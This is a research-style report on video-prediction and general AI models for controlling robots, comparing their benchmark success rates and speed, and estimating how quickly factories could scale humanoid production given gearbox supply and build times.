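A robot's reaction can be delayed by almost twice $L$, the time each prediction takes. If the drawer sticks just after the model has taken in a camera image, the robot can't respond until that prediction and the next one have finished. Large Video Planner needs several minutes on one A100 processor to generate a plan, so it can't react to events like this. The unoptimised version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds per prediction, so the delay could be up to 11 seconds. By February 2026, Ye and colleagues had cut the prediction time to 150 milliseconds, or about seven predictions a second, which reduces the longest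 delay to 0.3 seconds.

**Predicting several actions at once** keeps the robot moving while the model computes the next set. DreamZero predicts 48 movements at a time, which last 1.6 seconds. If each prediction took 5.7 seconds, the robot would stand still for at least 4.1 of them. At 150 milliseconds per prediction, the next set is ready long before the current one ends. Predicting in sets doesn't make the robot react any sooner to a problem such as a stuck drawer.

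**Taking fewer denoising steps** shortens the delay. DreamZero originally took 16 steps. Successive steps often change the result in nearly the same direction, so DreamZero was changed to reuse earlier calculations and run the full network only about four times. Together with two processors, lower-precision arithmetic and better-tuned code, this cut the delay to 350 milliseconds.

Going from four steps to one is harder because the video is still mostly noise when the model has to choose a movement. A version called DreamZero-Flash is trained for this. On a scale where 0 is pure noise and 1 is a clean video, the usual training covers all levels equally, with an average of 0.5. Flash draws the video's level from a distribution with an average of 0.125, while the levels for movements still cover the full range. The model therefore trains much more on predicting the right movement from very noisy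 video. The table shows how well each version did at a table-clearing task.

| Version | Denoising steps | Time per prediction | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 4 | 350 ms | 83% |
| DreamZero | 1 | 150 ms | 52% |
| DreamZero-Flash | 1 | 150 ms | 74% |

The standard errors are 6 to 10 percentage points, so Flash's exact cost in performance is uncertain.

**Skipping the video at run time** saves more time in some designs than in others. Zhang and colleagues describe policies that pass intermediate results from inside a video generator to a smaller network, which chooses the movements. These policies never finish the video, so they avoid most of the denoising steps, but nobody can watch the plan. In DreamZero, the movements need the same steps through the same large network as the video, and Ye and colleagues found that leaving out the video saved very little time. DreamGen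 avoids the problem because its generator finishes before the robot starts, so only the ordinary policy has to run fast enough to control the robot.

DreamZero's seven predictions a second also required two of Nvidia's GB200 processors, which are made for data centres, so a robot would have to send its camera images to them over a network, which adds delay. Vision-language-action models can run at over 20 predictions a second on consumer graphics cards. A smaller video model would help, but in Ye and colleagues' test on simple pick-and-place tasks, a 5-billion-parameter version scored 21%, against 50% for the 14-billion-parameter one, because its predicted videos went wrong more often.

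## Would realistic video generation set off a robotics boom?

Realistic video generation probably would not set off a robotics boom by itself. Training on video helps robots learn new tasks, but these robots still fail too often for most paid work. Since September 2026, general AI models that generate no video have beaten video-based robot models on some tests.

The argument for a boom has four premises:

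1. Generators trained on abundant video learn how objects behave.
2. That knowledge transfers to action with little robot data.
3. The resulting robots are reliable enough to be worth buying.
4. Factories can then make enough of them.

Supporters of video models mostly argue for the first two. Nvidia's DreamGen team presented generated video as a way to replace teleoperation with computing. Du argues that most robot models rely on knowledge from text, which leaves out details of how things move, and that video supplies those details. Predicting video "aligns more closely with physics than language does," he says in the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*.

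According to MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, MIT research group leader Vincent Sitzmann expects robots to have their own "LLM moment", when a single model that has learned physics replaces a collection of separate tools. But he describes an AI that could work out how to use a completely new robot as a "decades-out goal", so he isn't predicting that a boom is close.

### Do video generators know how objects behave?

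*Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (Deng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 video generators on robot scenes. Its benchmark, RBench, has 650 cases, each with a picture of a robot and an instruction. Every generator made three videos per case. AI models then checked the videos for missing steps and for physical errors, such as objects that float, appear from nowhere, or move with a gripper that isn't touching them. The benchmark also measured how much and how smoothly the robot moved.

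The table shows some of the results. Each score is the average of several marks out of 1, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the videos were right.

| Generator | Rank | Average | Handling objects | Four-legged robots | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.6 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.546 | 0.723 | 0.667 |
| Veo 3 | 5 | 0.563 | 0.521 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 9 | 0.464 | 0.358 | 0.658 | 0.626 |
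| DreamGen (GR1 robot) | 12 | 0.420 | 0.312 | 0.579 | 0.575 |
| Wan 2.2, small version | 16 | 0.380 | 0.331 | 0.590 | 0.607 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 17 | 0.362 | 0.208 | 0.664 | 0.561 |

Sora 2 Pro, OpenAI's generator, did worse than several free models. Deng and colleagues suggest that entertainment models prioritize smooth, cinematic motion over physical accuracy. OpenAI's content filter blocked about 50 of the 650 cases, but even if these were scored as zero, excluding them would raise Sora's average only to about 0.39. So video that looks better to a film audience is not necessarily more useful for robotics.

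Deng and colleagues also conclude that video generators are worse at showing robots handling objects than walking. The difference is clear for four-legged robots, but Wan 2.6 scored the same for humanoids as for single robot arms (0.666). The low scores for handling objects are still a problem for humanoids, because robots can already learn to walk in a simulator.

Video generators are improving quickly. Wan's average score rose from 0.399 for version 2.1 to 0.607 for version 2.6, and newer models will probably do better. Training Wan 2.1 on 200,000 robot clips also raised its score to 0.446.

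A high RBench score still doesn't show that a robot could follow the video. When 30 people compared videos from ten of the generators, their ranking nearly matched RBench's, so the benchmark is a good guide to what looks right, but nobody turned those videos into robot movements. The EVA experiment did this with its own videos. People judged 84% of them perfect, but a simulated robot completed only 52% of the tasks.

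A generator with a low score can also be useful. DreamGen scored a mediocre 0.420, yet a humanoid learned 22 new behaviours from its videos. Generators can evidently show roughly how a microwave is opened, which helps a robot even when the contact between hand and handle is wrong.

### Does the knowledge carry over to action?

*OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built a strong robot policy from the small version of Wan 2.2, which ranked 16th on RBench. The researchers first trained the model on more video, without any record of the robots' movements. They then added a second network for actions and trained both networks on demonstrations.

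On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks, the policy succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the same design without the extra video training. The extra training also changed how the generator works. The original Wan produces all the frames of a clip together, so early frames can depend on later ones. The new version produces video in short stretches, each based only on what came before, which suits a robot because it has only past frames to work from. Yu and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the extra video.

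The result supports video training but not the idea that ordinary internet video is enough. Yu and colleagues list 14,640 hours of footage in the extra training. About 95% of it shows robots, and half of it comes from simulation. Only 221 hours come from a dataset of people doing everyday activities. Before this training, the policy did worse than $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model that scored 85.2%. Robot footage without movement data is easier to pool than full recordings, but people still had to run the robots or build the simulations.

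A second experiment gives more hope that robot data from some tasks can be used for others. Yu and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on one set of simulated tasks, then froze it and adapted only the video generator to four new tasks. The robot completed the new tasks 21.5% of the time when the inverse dynamics model was trained only on successful demonstrations, and 84% of the time when the training also included other movements from the same starting positions, many of which achieved nothing. A policy fully trained on the new tasks reached 93%.

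So a robot may need to learn only once how moving its arms changes what it sees, provided it tries a wide range of movements and not just the correct ones. But the video generator had already trained on the new tasks, and the whole experiment took place in simulation.

Video companies are now releasing robot models. Runway's *Praxis-1*, a world action model with downloadable weights, builds on the company's video generators to control real robots. *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), from Black Forest Labs, a company known for image generation, describes a similar model with 7 billion parameters. The model ranked first on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, with a success rate of 42.9%.

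| Model on RoboLab-120 | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action | world action model | 42.9% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | world action model | 36.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | vision-language-action model | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | world action model | 25.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | vision-language-action model | 7.2% |

The top-ranked model on this benchmark still fails more than half the time. Predicting video doesn't guarantee a higher rank, since $\pi_{0.5}$ beat DreamZero, a video-predicting model, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

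FLUX 3 Action makes slow video generation look like a temporary problem. On one Nvidia B200 processor, it takes about a tenth of a second to plan 2.13 seconds of robot movement. A faster version needs less than a third of that time and still succeeds 38% of the time.

World action models don't lead on RoboDojo. A different project with the same name, *OpenWAM* (2026), trained OpenWAM-α on first-person human video and robot data. In the ranking that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) published in September in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, OpenWAM-α completed 11.9% of the tasks. GalaxeaVLA, a vision-language-action model, completed 14.9%, and DM0.5, the best trained policy, completed 19.3%.

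Video training clearly makes robots better at tasks for which they have some demonstrations. The evidence that it helps with unfamiliar tasks is weaker, and most of the successful models also trained on thousands of hours of robot footage.

### Are these robots reliable enough to buy?

On two real robot arms, Yu and colleagues' policy succeeded 92% of the time at three tasks it had trained on: putting bread in a toaster and switching it on, finishing the last layer of a small Rubik's cube, and sorting cups by colour. That is excellent for a research robot, but at that rate it would finish ten such tasks in a row without a mistake only 43% of the time ($0.92^{10}$).

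Missing touch and force data explain some of the failures, because even a perfect video generator can't show a robot how hard to squeeze. The gap matters less for some tasks. Yu and colleagues' robot used cameras and readings from its own joints to handle the toaster and the cube, which both require careful pushing. Glass, food and tight-fitting parts leave less room for error.

Errors in the predicted video can also cause a robot to make mistakes. *ImageWAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a failed attempt in which the predicted video distorted the objects the robot was supposed to handle, and the robot acted on the distorted video. Du points out that physical tasks leave little room for such errors, because each movement depends on the ones before it.

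Long tasks may still be possible. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *Can world models unlock general purpose robotics*. But Minecraft's physics is much simpler than a kitchen's, and mistakes there do no physical damage.

Memory is a separate weakness. On RoboDojo's long tasks, OpenWAM-α succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 19.5% for DM0.5. But on tasks that require remembering what the robot saw earlier, OpenWAM-α succeeded only 9% of the time, compared with 47% for DM0.5. A robot whose model predicts the next two seconds well can still search the same cupboard twice. Better-looking video wouldn't fix this problem, though DM0.5's score suggests that it can be fixed.

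The most reliable robots described so far became reliable by other means. AgiBot's fleet reached 97% through practice, and Generalist's GEN-1 reached 99% on some tasks with recordings of those tasks and better training methods. A policy that learned from video could also practise as AgiBot's fleet did. Video would then shorten the first stage of training but leave most of the work of going from 90% to 99%.

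### Can robots do without generated video?

*ImageWAM* tests whether a robot needs a whole video. An image editor such as FLUX.2 can turn a picture of an open drawer and the words "close the drawer" into a picture of a closed one. Zhang and colleagues trained an editor to predict only how the scene will look at the end of the next set of movements. When the robot is working, the editor runs for just one step, leaving the picture unfinished, and a second network uses the intermediate results to choose the movements.

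The tests used two real arms that stacked bowls, folded towels, put a marker in a drawer and hung up a cup, with 100 demonstrations per task. The image-based policy succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 79% for FastWAM, which had trained on predicting video, and 72.3% for $\pi_{0.5}$. With about 100 trials per task, the 5.5-point lead over FastWAM is about two standard errors, so the safer conclusion is that image editing did at least as well. It was also faster, taking 263 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 1,081 for a version of FastWAM that generates the video first.

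FastWAM predicts future video only during training, yet it scored 97.6% on the LIBERO benchmarks. Yu and colleagues' policy scored 97.8% on LIBERO-Long when it generated video before choosing its actions, and 97.0% when the video and action predictions couldn't influence each other. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning to predict video during training, and little from using the prediction before acting. However, nearly every recent model scores above 90% on these benchmarks, which leaves little room for a difference to show. All these robots had also been trained on demonstrations of the tasks. Generating video first may matter more when a robot has to do something new.

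Meta's V-JEPA 2 also predicts what will happen next. It compresses each scene into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change, so it doesn't have to generate details such as every reflection on a cup. It chooses an action by comparing the predicted results of many possible movements with a picture of the goal. Bessemer, an investment firm, reports that Meta trained the model on over a million hours of internet video and then only 62 hours of robot video. The model then succeeded 80% of the time at picking up and placing objects with real robot arms in different labs, without training on those tasks.

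That is about 16,000 hours of ordinary video for each hour of robot video. The result is the best evidence here that robots can learn from little robot data. It is also evidence that they don't need realistic video generation, since V-JEPA 2 can't do it. But picking up and placing objects is the easiest kind of task, and an 80% success rate would be far too low for a warehouse.

### General models take the controls

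OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 3 September 2026. Within weeks, people had used it to steer robots without further training. A cheap robot arm under its control painted the Golden Gate Bridge.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports the first large test. The researchers gave Astra an instruction, a description of the task, images from three cameras, and the positions of the robot's joints. Astra replied with a target position for one or both hands. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements and carried them out. Astra then received new images, and the cycle could repeat up to 100 times per attempt.

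Astra completed 22.5% of 2,100 attempts at RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, more than any of the 40 trained robot policies on the public ranking. That comparison slightly favours Astra because the other policies didn't get the task descriptions. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same software as Astra.

Astra's strengths and weaknesses were almost the reverse of a trained policy's. It arranged objects to form the largest number in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy reached 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy, and it never inserted the tubes in a rack. Across all precision tasks, it succeeded 4% of the time. In tests on real robots, unsafe movements damaged equipment.

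*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou et al., 2026) reports the same pattern. Astra succeeded 76% of the time on the simulated RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, while the image-editing policy scored 93% after training on 27,500 demonstrations. Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time on new tasks that required exact alignment and turning, and 40% of the time on real robots. It could use touch-sensor readings to correct its movements, so it may be possible to add touch without training a new model from scratch.

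In simple real-world tests, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot, which requires more precision, in only two of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). When someone had it control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model couldn't keep up.

These results count both for and against Du's view of language models. Astra fails where he would expect, at contact, moving targets and anything that depends on fine physical judgement. But it also has a useful understanding of space and objects, which it gained without generating video.

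General models also improved fast that autumn. XDOF, a company that builds tools for robotics, tests models on 16 real tasks with two arms and repeats each task 30 times. Astra's success rate was 19.6%. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model could tie a knot and could also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

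The most relevant test for this question is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which general models controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands, though only in simulation. The models practised each of ten tasks five times, kept their notes and code, and then tried each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart.

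The models did worst at the housework that people most want from a humanoid. In 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

### What a general model costs to run

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 took the top two places, ahead of every specialised robot model. On five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, the top policy now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

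On the hardest tasks of a real-robot version of RoboDojo, the best general model finishes about one in ten. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and uses $115 of computing. These figures include the failed attempts. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, then on average

$$\text{cost per finished task} = \frac{c}{p}$$

With $p = 0.1$, an attempt costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes. Playground calculates that if progress continued for another year at the pace since September, the model would finish nine in ten of the tasks, at about $12 and three minutes each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them.

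Even under the faster forecast, a robot would cost much more than a human worker. A worker paid $30 an hour costs $1.50 for three minutes and would probably finish sooner. To match that, the computing would have to become about eight times cheaper, even without counting the cost of the robot. That may well happen, since Playground's forecast includes savings from fewer failures but not from cheaper attempts. But the forecast also extrapolates three months of progress over a year, and Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in them.

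The newest general AI models do much better on robot tasks than their coding skills would predict, so Playground suggests that AI companies may have started training them specifically for robots. If so, robot ability doesn't come from general intelligence alone, and progress will depend on how much these companies invest in it.

Roboticists disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, says that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a smaller backup model for when its internet connection failed.

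### Would a boom need video models?

The table lists the main success rates, with simulated and real tests listed separately. The tests differ too much in difficulty for a direct ranking. For instance, LIBERO-Long is far easier than RoboDojo.

| Test | Model | Success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated** | | | |
| LIBERO-Long | world action model | 97.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| RoboLab-120 | world action model | 42.9% | Black Forest Labs |
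| Unitree G1, ten tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% | Artificial Analysis |
| RoboDojo | GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | *An Unexpected Robot Policy* |
| **Real robots** | | | |
| Three tasks with demonstrations | world action model | 92% | Yu and colleagues |
| Four tasks with demonstrations | image editor | 84.5% | *ImageWAM* |
| Picking and placing, no demonstrations | V-JEPA 2 | 80% | Bessemer Venture Partners |
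| XDOF's 16 tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% | 量子位 |

A boom would need robots that choose sensible actions and carry them out quickly and precisely. General models are now best at choosing actions, and small specialised policies are better at carrying them out, so combining them is an obvious next step. Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra and $\pi_{0.5}$ together succeeded 48% of the time on some of RoboDojo's tasks. The pair also used 45% fewer tokens than Astra alone, which lowers the running cost. Black Forest Labs found that pairing its fast model with a general one produced up to 54% more successes per dollar.

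The fast part of such a system could be a world action model, but Galbot's wasn't, so video models are helpful but not necessary. They are most useful where demonstrations are scarce, because they can supply examples of new movements. Robots could also practise inside an accurate video generator, without people to judge each attempt and reset the scene. That would speed up the training that has produced the most reliable robots so far, and it is probably the strongest reason to expect better video to lead to a boom.

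But video generators would first have to stop showing robots succeeding at a task after failed contact, and more realistic lighting and smoother motion wouldn't fix this. Footage that includes failures, ideally with touch and force readings, is most likely to help, but very little of it is on the internet.

The evidence partly supports the first two premises. Video generators can predict much of how objects behave but are weak on contact, and what they learn transfers to robots, usually with the help of thousands of hours of robot footage. The premise about reliability doesn't yet hold for any kind of model outside a narrow set of practised tasks. That could change suddenly, given how much general models improved in one autumn, and deployment would then depend on how fast factories can build the robots.

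## How fast could factories raise output?

If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could probably be building several million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Gearbox supply and the time needed to equip factories would limit output more than money or floor space. The main estimates come from Denain and Rivière, who assumed that a robot could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost, making demand almost unlimited.

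Demand currently limits output. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that the next test for Chinese makers is whether their robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building them at scale, and no longer whether the makers can do so.

### How fast has production grown in past emergencies?

Denain and Rivière looked at cases where a war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

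| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

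They estimate an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2, excluding rubber and drones. Rubber production started from almost nothing, which makes a large growth factor easier to reach, and building the industry still took four years and enormous government funding. The drone figure is probably low because it averages in civilian drones. Production of small drones piloted by video link, many of them built in workshops, passed 2 million a year.

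To apply this to humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is then doubling every nine months, or growing by a factor of 2.52 a year. That starting point still looks reasonable. Counterpoint's count for the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to 64,000 robots a year, which would reach 200,000 on time if it doubled every ten months. Three years of accelerated growth then give

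$$200{,}000 \times (2.52 \times 1.4)^3 \approx 9 \text{ million}$$

$$200{,}000 \times (2.52 \times 2.2)^3 \approx 34 \text{ million}$$

Denain and Rivière round this to 10–30 million a year. US tank production is arguably the closest match, because it was already growing about as fast as they expect humanoid production to grow. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison, since the tank acceleration would give 17 million and the drone figure would give 5.5 million.

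In peacetime, nobody could order carmakers to build robots the way wartime governments could order them to build tanks. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would offer much larger profits than a tank did.

### Factory space and building time

Agility's RoboFab plant covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that it would really reach 60% of the target:

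$$\frac{6{,}000}{70{,}000} \approx 0.09 \text{ humanoids per square foot a year}$$

Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. At 0.09 humanoids per square foot, building ten million a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. At a similar density, the world's car factories would cover about 900 million square feet, so the project would be large but not unprecedented.

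The figure of 0.09 robots per square foot is based on a target. RoboFab currently builds at most 500 robots a year, or 0.007 per square foot. Tesla's plans suggest that the true figure could be much higher than 0.09. Its Optimus line in Fremont, California, replaces the lines for two car models, which Tesla said in 2025 could make 100,000 cars a year. Musk says the new line could make 1 million robots a year, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). If a factory can make ten robots a year in the space it needs to make one car a year, ten million robots a year would require about 10 million square feet.

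That is plausible for a machine that weighs a twentieth as much as a car, but Tesla hasn't demonstrated it. The company called Fremont an "Early Ramp" in its third-quarter update and gave no output target, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) points out.

A shortage of workers is unlikely to limit output. Denain and Rivière estimate that 20 such plants would need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000–120,000 to run them. Scaling up RoboFab's planned workforce of 500 in proportion to output would give nearly 800,000, though large plants should need fewer people per robot. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train people while the plants were being built.

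Time is a bigger problem. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could realistically be built in 6–9 months if cost were not a constraint, although 10–12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker, at 6–10 months. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8–10 months.

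Tesla's experience is a check on these times. *Tesla's EV platform powers Optimus scale production edge* (Liao, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said Tesla had converted a car line for Optimus in 46 days and would start mass production at the end of July. But according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the company was still installing the lines in July, and it announced the start of production only in October. The 46 days presumably covered only part of the work.

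Tesla began building a separate Optimus factory in Texas at the end of March 2026 and had put up most of the steel frame by September (Zhou 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*). It eventually wants to make 10 million robots a year there, as many as Denain and Rivière would spread over 20 plants. A Western company can evidently put up a building quickly, but it then has to install the machines and get them working together.

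A finished factory also takes time to reach full speed. Musk expects Fremont to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach a rate of 1 million robots a year. By December he predicted large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). He had warned in Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (2026) that output would grow very slowly for a long time at first because every part of the robot is new. A carmaker can buy wheels and windshields from existing suppliers, but for Optimus, he said, "there is no supply chain." Later factories should start up faster because they can copy a production line that already works.

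### Not enough gearboxes

If today's suppliers make $S_i$ of component $i$ each year, and a robot needs $n_i$ of them, the number of robots that makers can build is

$$N = \min_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

Reducers, the precision gearboxes at a robot's joints, limit output the most. A humanoid needs six planetary reducers, which are used in heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 robots.

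The table gives Denain and Rivière's limits for the main components, and how much output would have to grow to supply ten million humanoids a year.

| Component | Humanoids a year at today's output | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8 times |
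| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7 times |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2,500,000 each | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.2 times |

These limits would apply only if robot makers got the world's entire supply of parts. Factories that build industrial arms and other machines will keep buying reducers, so the true limits are lower. Public data on some of the other parts is poor, and Denain and Rivière think they have probably underestimated how many of those parts suppliers make. Cameras, bearings, wiring and batteries don't limit output at this scale.

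Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. The robot in these calculations is a low- to mid-range model with simple hands. It has 22 reducers: six planetary, four cycloidal and 12 compact strain wave reducers, which suit wrists and fingers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and say that hands this complex could require three or more times as many reducers. If the number tripled to 66 and the extra 44 were all strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 strain wave reducers. Today's 12 million would then supply only about 210,000 robots. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than existing suppliers are set up to make.

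Denain and Rivière don't think this would necessarily slow things down, because warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require a human-like hand, and a simple gripper with good software can do precise work. But their scenario begins with robots that can do most manual tasks. If those tasks require complex hands, the limit of 500,000 is too high.

### How fast could reducer supply grow?

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because they need to be accurate to micrometers rather than nanometers and don't require a clean room. Chinese suppliers are also expanding aggressively and accepting low margins. Based on current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. With a demand shock, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5–15 million a year.

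Recent sales are in line with the slower path. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) gives estimates that China's market for harmonic (strain wave) reducers will grow 26%, from 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 to 4.8 billion in 2026. At that rate, the market would double in three years. The number of reducers sold may be growing faster if prices are falling. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that planetary reducers also led growth at the manufacturer Apex Dynamics in the first half of 2026.

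If output doubles by the end of 2027, the faster path would then require a big change, with output growing about 70–150% a year to reach 10 to 30 times today's level by the end of 2030.

New ways of making parts could speed up production. *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫* (张佳星, 2026) reports on an August 2026 conference where the head of the components company Schaeffler in China spoke. He said that the industry generally machines one type of reducer for robots, which is slow, and that Schaeffler had switched to stamping it. He added that assembling a single joint still takes dozens of bolts. Robot makers can also change their designs to avoid scarce parts. Unitree mostly uses low-ratio gearboxes, which are easier to make, but its robots overheat as a result.

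### The estimate for 2030

Denain and Rivière assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027 and that companies spend much of 2028 building factories. That leaves about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030. They reach three conclusions about yearly output at that point:

- 1.5–3 million humanoids is clearly achievable.
- 5–10 million is plausible if reducer suppliers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule.
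- More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands.

The range for "clearly achievable" is cautious. If output kept doubling every nine months from 200,000, it would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030 without any shock, so the range makes sense only if growth would have slowed further without a shock.

Factories built before the shock would also shorten the delay. If Fremont reaches its planned rate by early 2028, that one line would make five times as many robots as Denain and Rivière expect from the whole world at the end of 2027. Tesla and its Chinese rivals are already building capacity well ahead of proven demand, so 2028 might not be such a slow year.

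Even so, the fleet would take longer to reach ten million. If yearly output rises smoothly from $R_0$ to $R_1$ over three years, the number of robots built is

$$\frac{3\,(R_1 - R_0)}{\ln(R_1/R_0)}$$

If annual output grew from 200,000 to 3 million robots, factories would add about 3.1 million robots to the fleet. If it grew to 10 million, they would add about 7.5 million. In the faster case, the fleet would pass ten million in early 2031, or somewhat later if 2028 were slow or many of the early robots had already broken.

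### Could car factories build a billion robots a year?

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, makes a far more aggressive estimate. Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares robots and cars by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, and a robot weighs about 80 kg. If converting the factories wastes half their capacity, they could make

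$$\frac{90 \text{ million} \times 1{,}500}{80} \times 0.5 \approx 840 \text{ million}$$

robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might take less than five years.

A robot's weight is a poor guide to how hard it is to make. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times what suppliers now produce. Commenters on *How quickly could robots scale up*, on the forum LessWrong, also argued that a robot has more motors and joints than a car. One suggested that lithium supply could be a limit too, but batteries seem a less serious constraint than reducers. Assuming 2 kWh per robot, a billion robots would need about as much battery capacity as the world now makes in a year.

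The wartime figures don't support five years either. To go from Todd's starting point of 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, output would have to grow tenfold every year. At the rate American fighter plane production grew, it would take 11 years. Todd says the scale-up would probably take much longer if car factories couldn't be converted, about 17 years with output doubling every year.

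### What if AI ran the scale-up?

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the scale-up. An AI able to control a robot in most manual jobs would probably be good at planning factories too. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how output could rise before robots can do all the work. AI could direct human workers through devices such as cameras and earpieces, which the note estimates would double what each worker produces. It estimates that AI direction would also triple the productivity of firms, because the best firms are about three times as productive as the average. Office workers who moved into manual jobs could double output again. Multiplied together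 and rounded, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

That seems too optimistic for reducers. Top firms may owe much of their lead to better machines or products, which an earpiece can't supply. If a machine needs ten minutes to cut a gear, better instructions for its operator won't reduce that to one minute. AI could still help a lot by redesigning parts, scheduling deliveries and finding faults in new production lines, which would shorten the slow start that Musk describes.

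### Robots building robots

Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that help build more robots. Forethought argues that such robots would eventually make growth much faster, because each generation of robots and factories could build a larger one. It estimates the first doubling time in two ways.

One estimate compares the value of what factories produce with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If all of that output went into building more factories, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to reduce this to a year or less.

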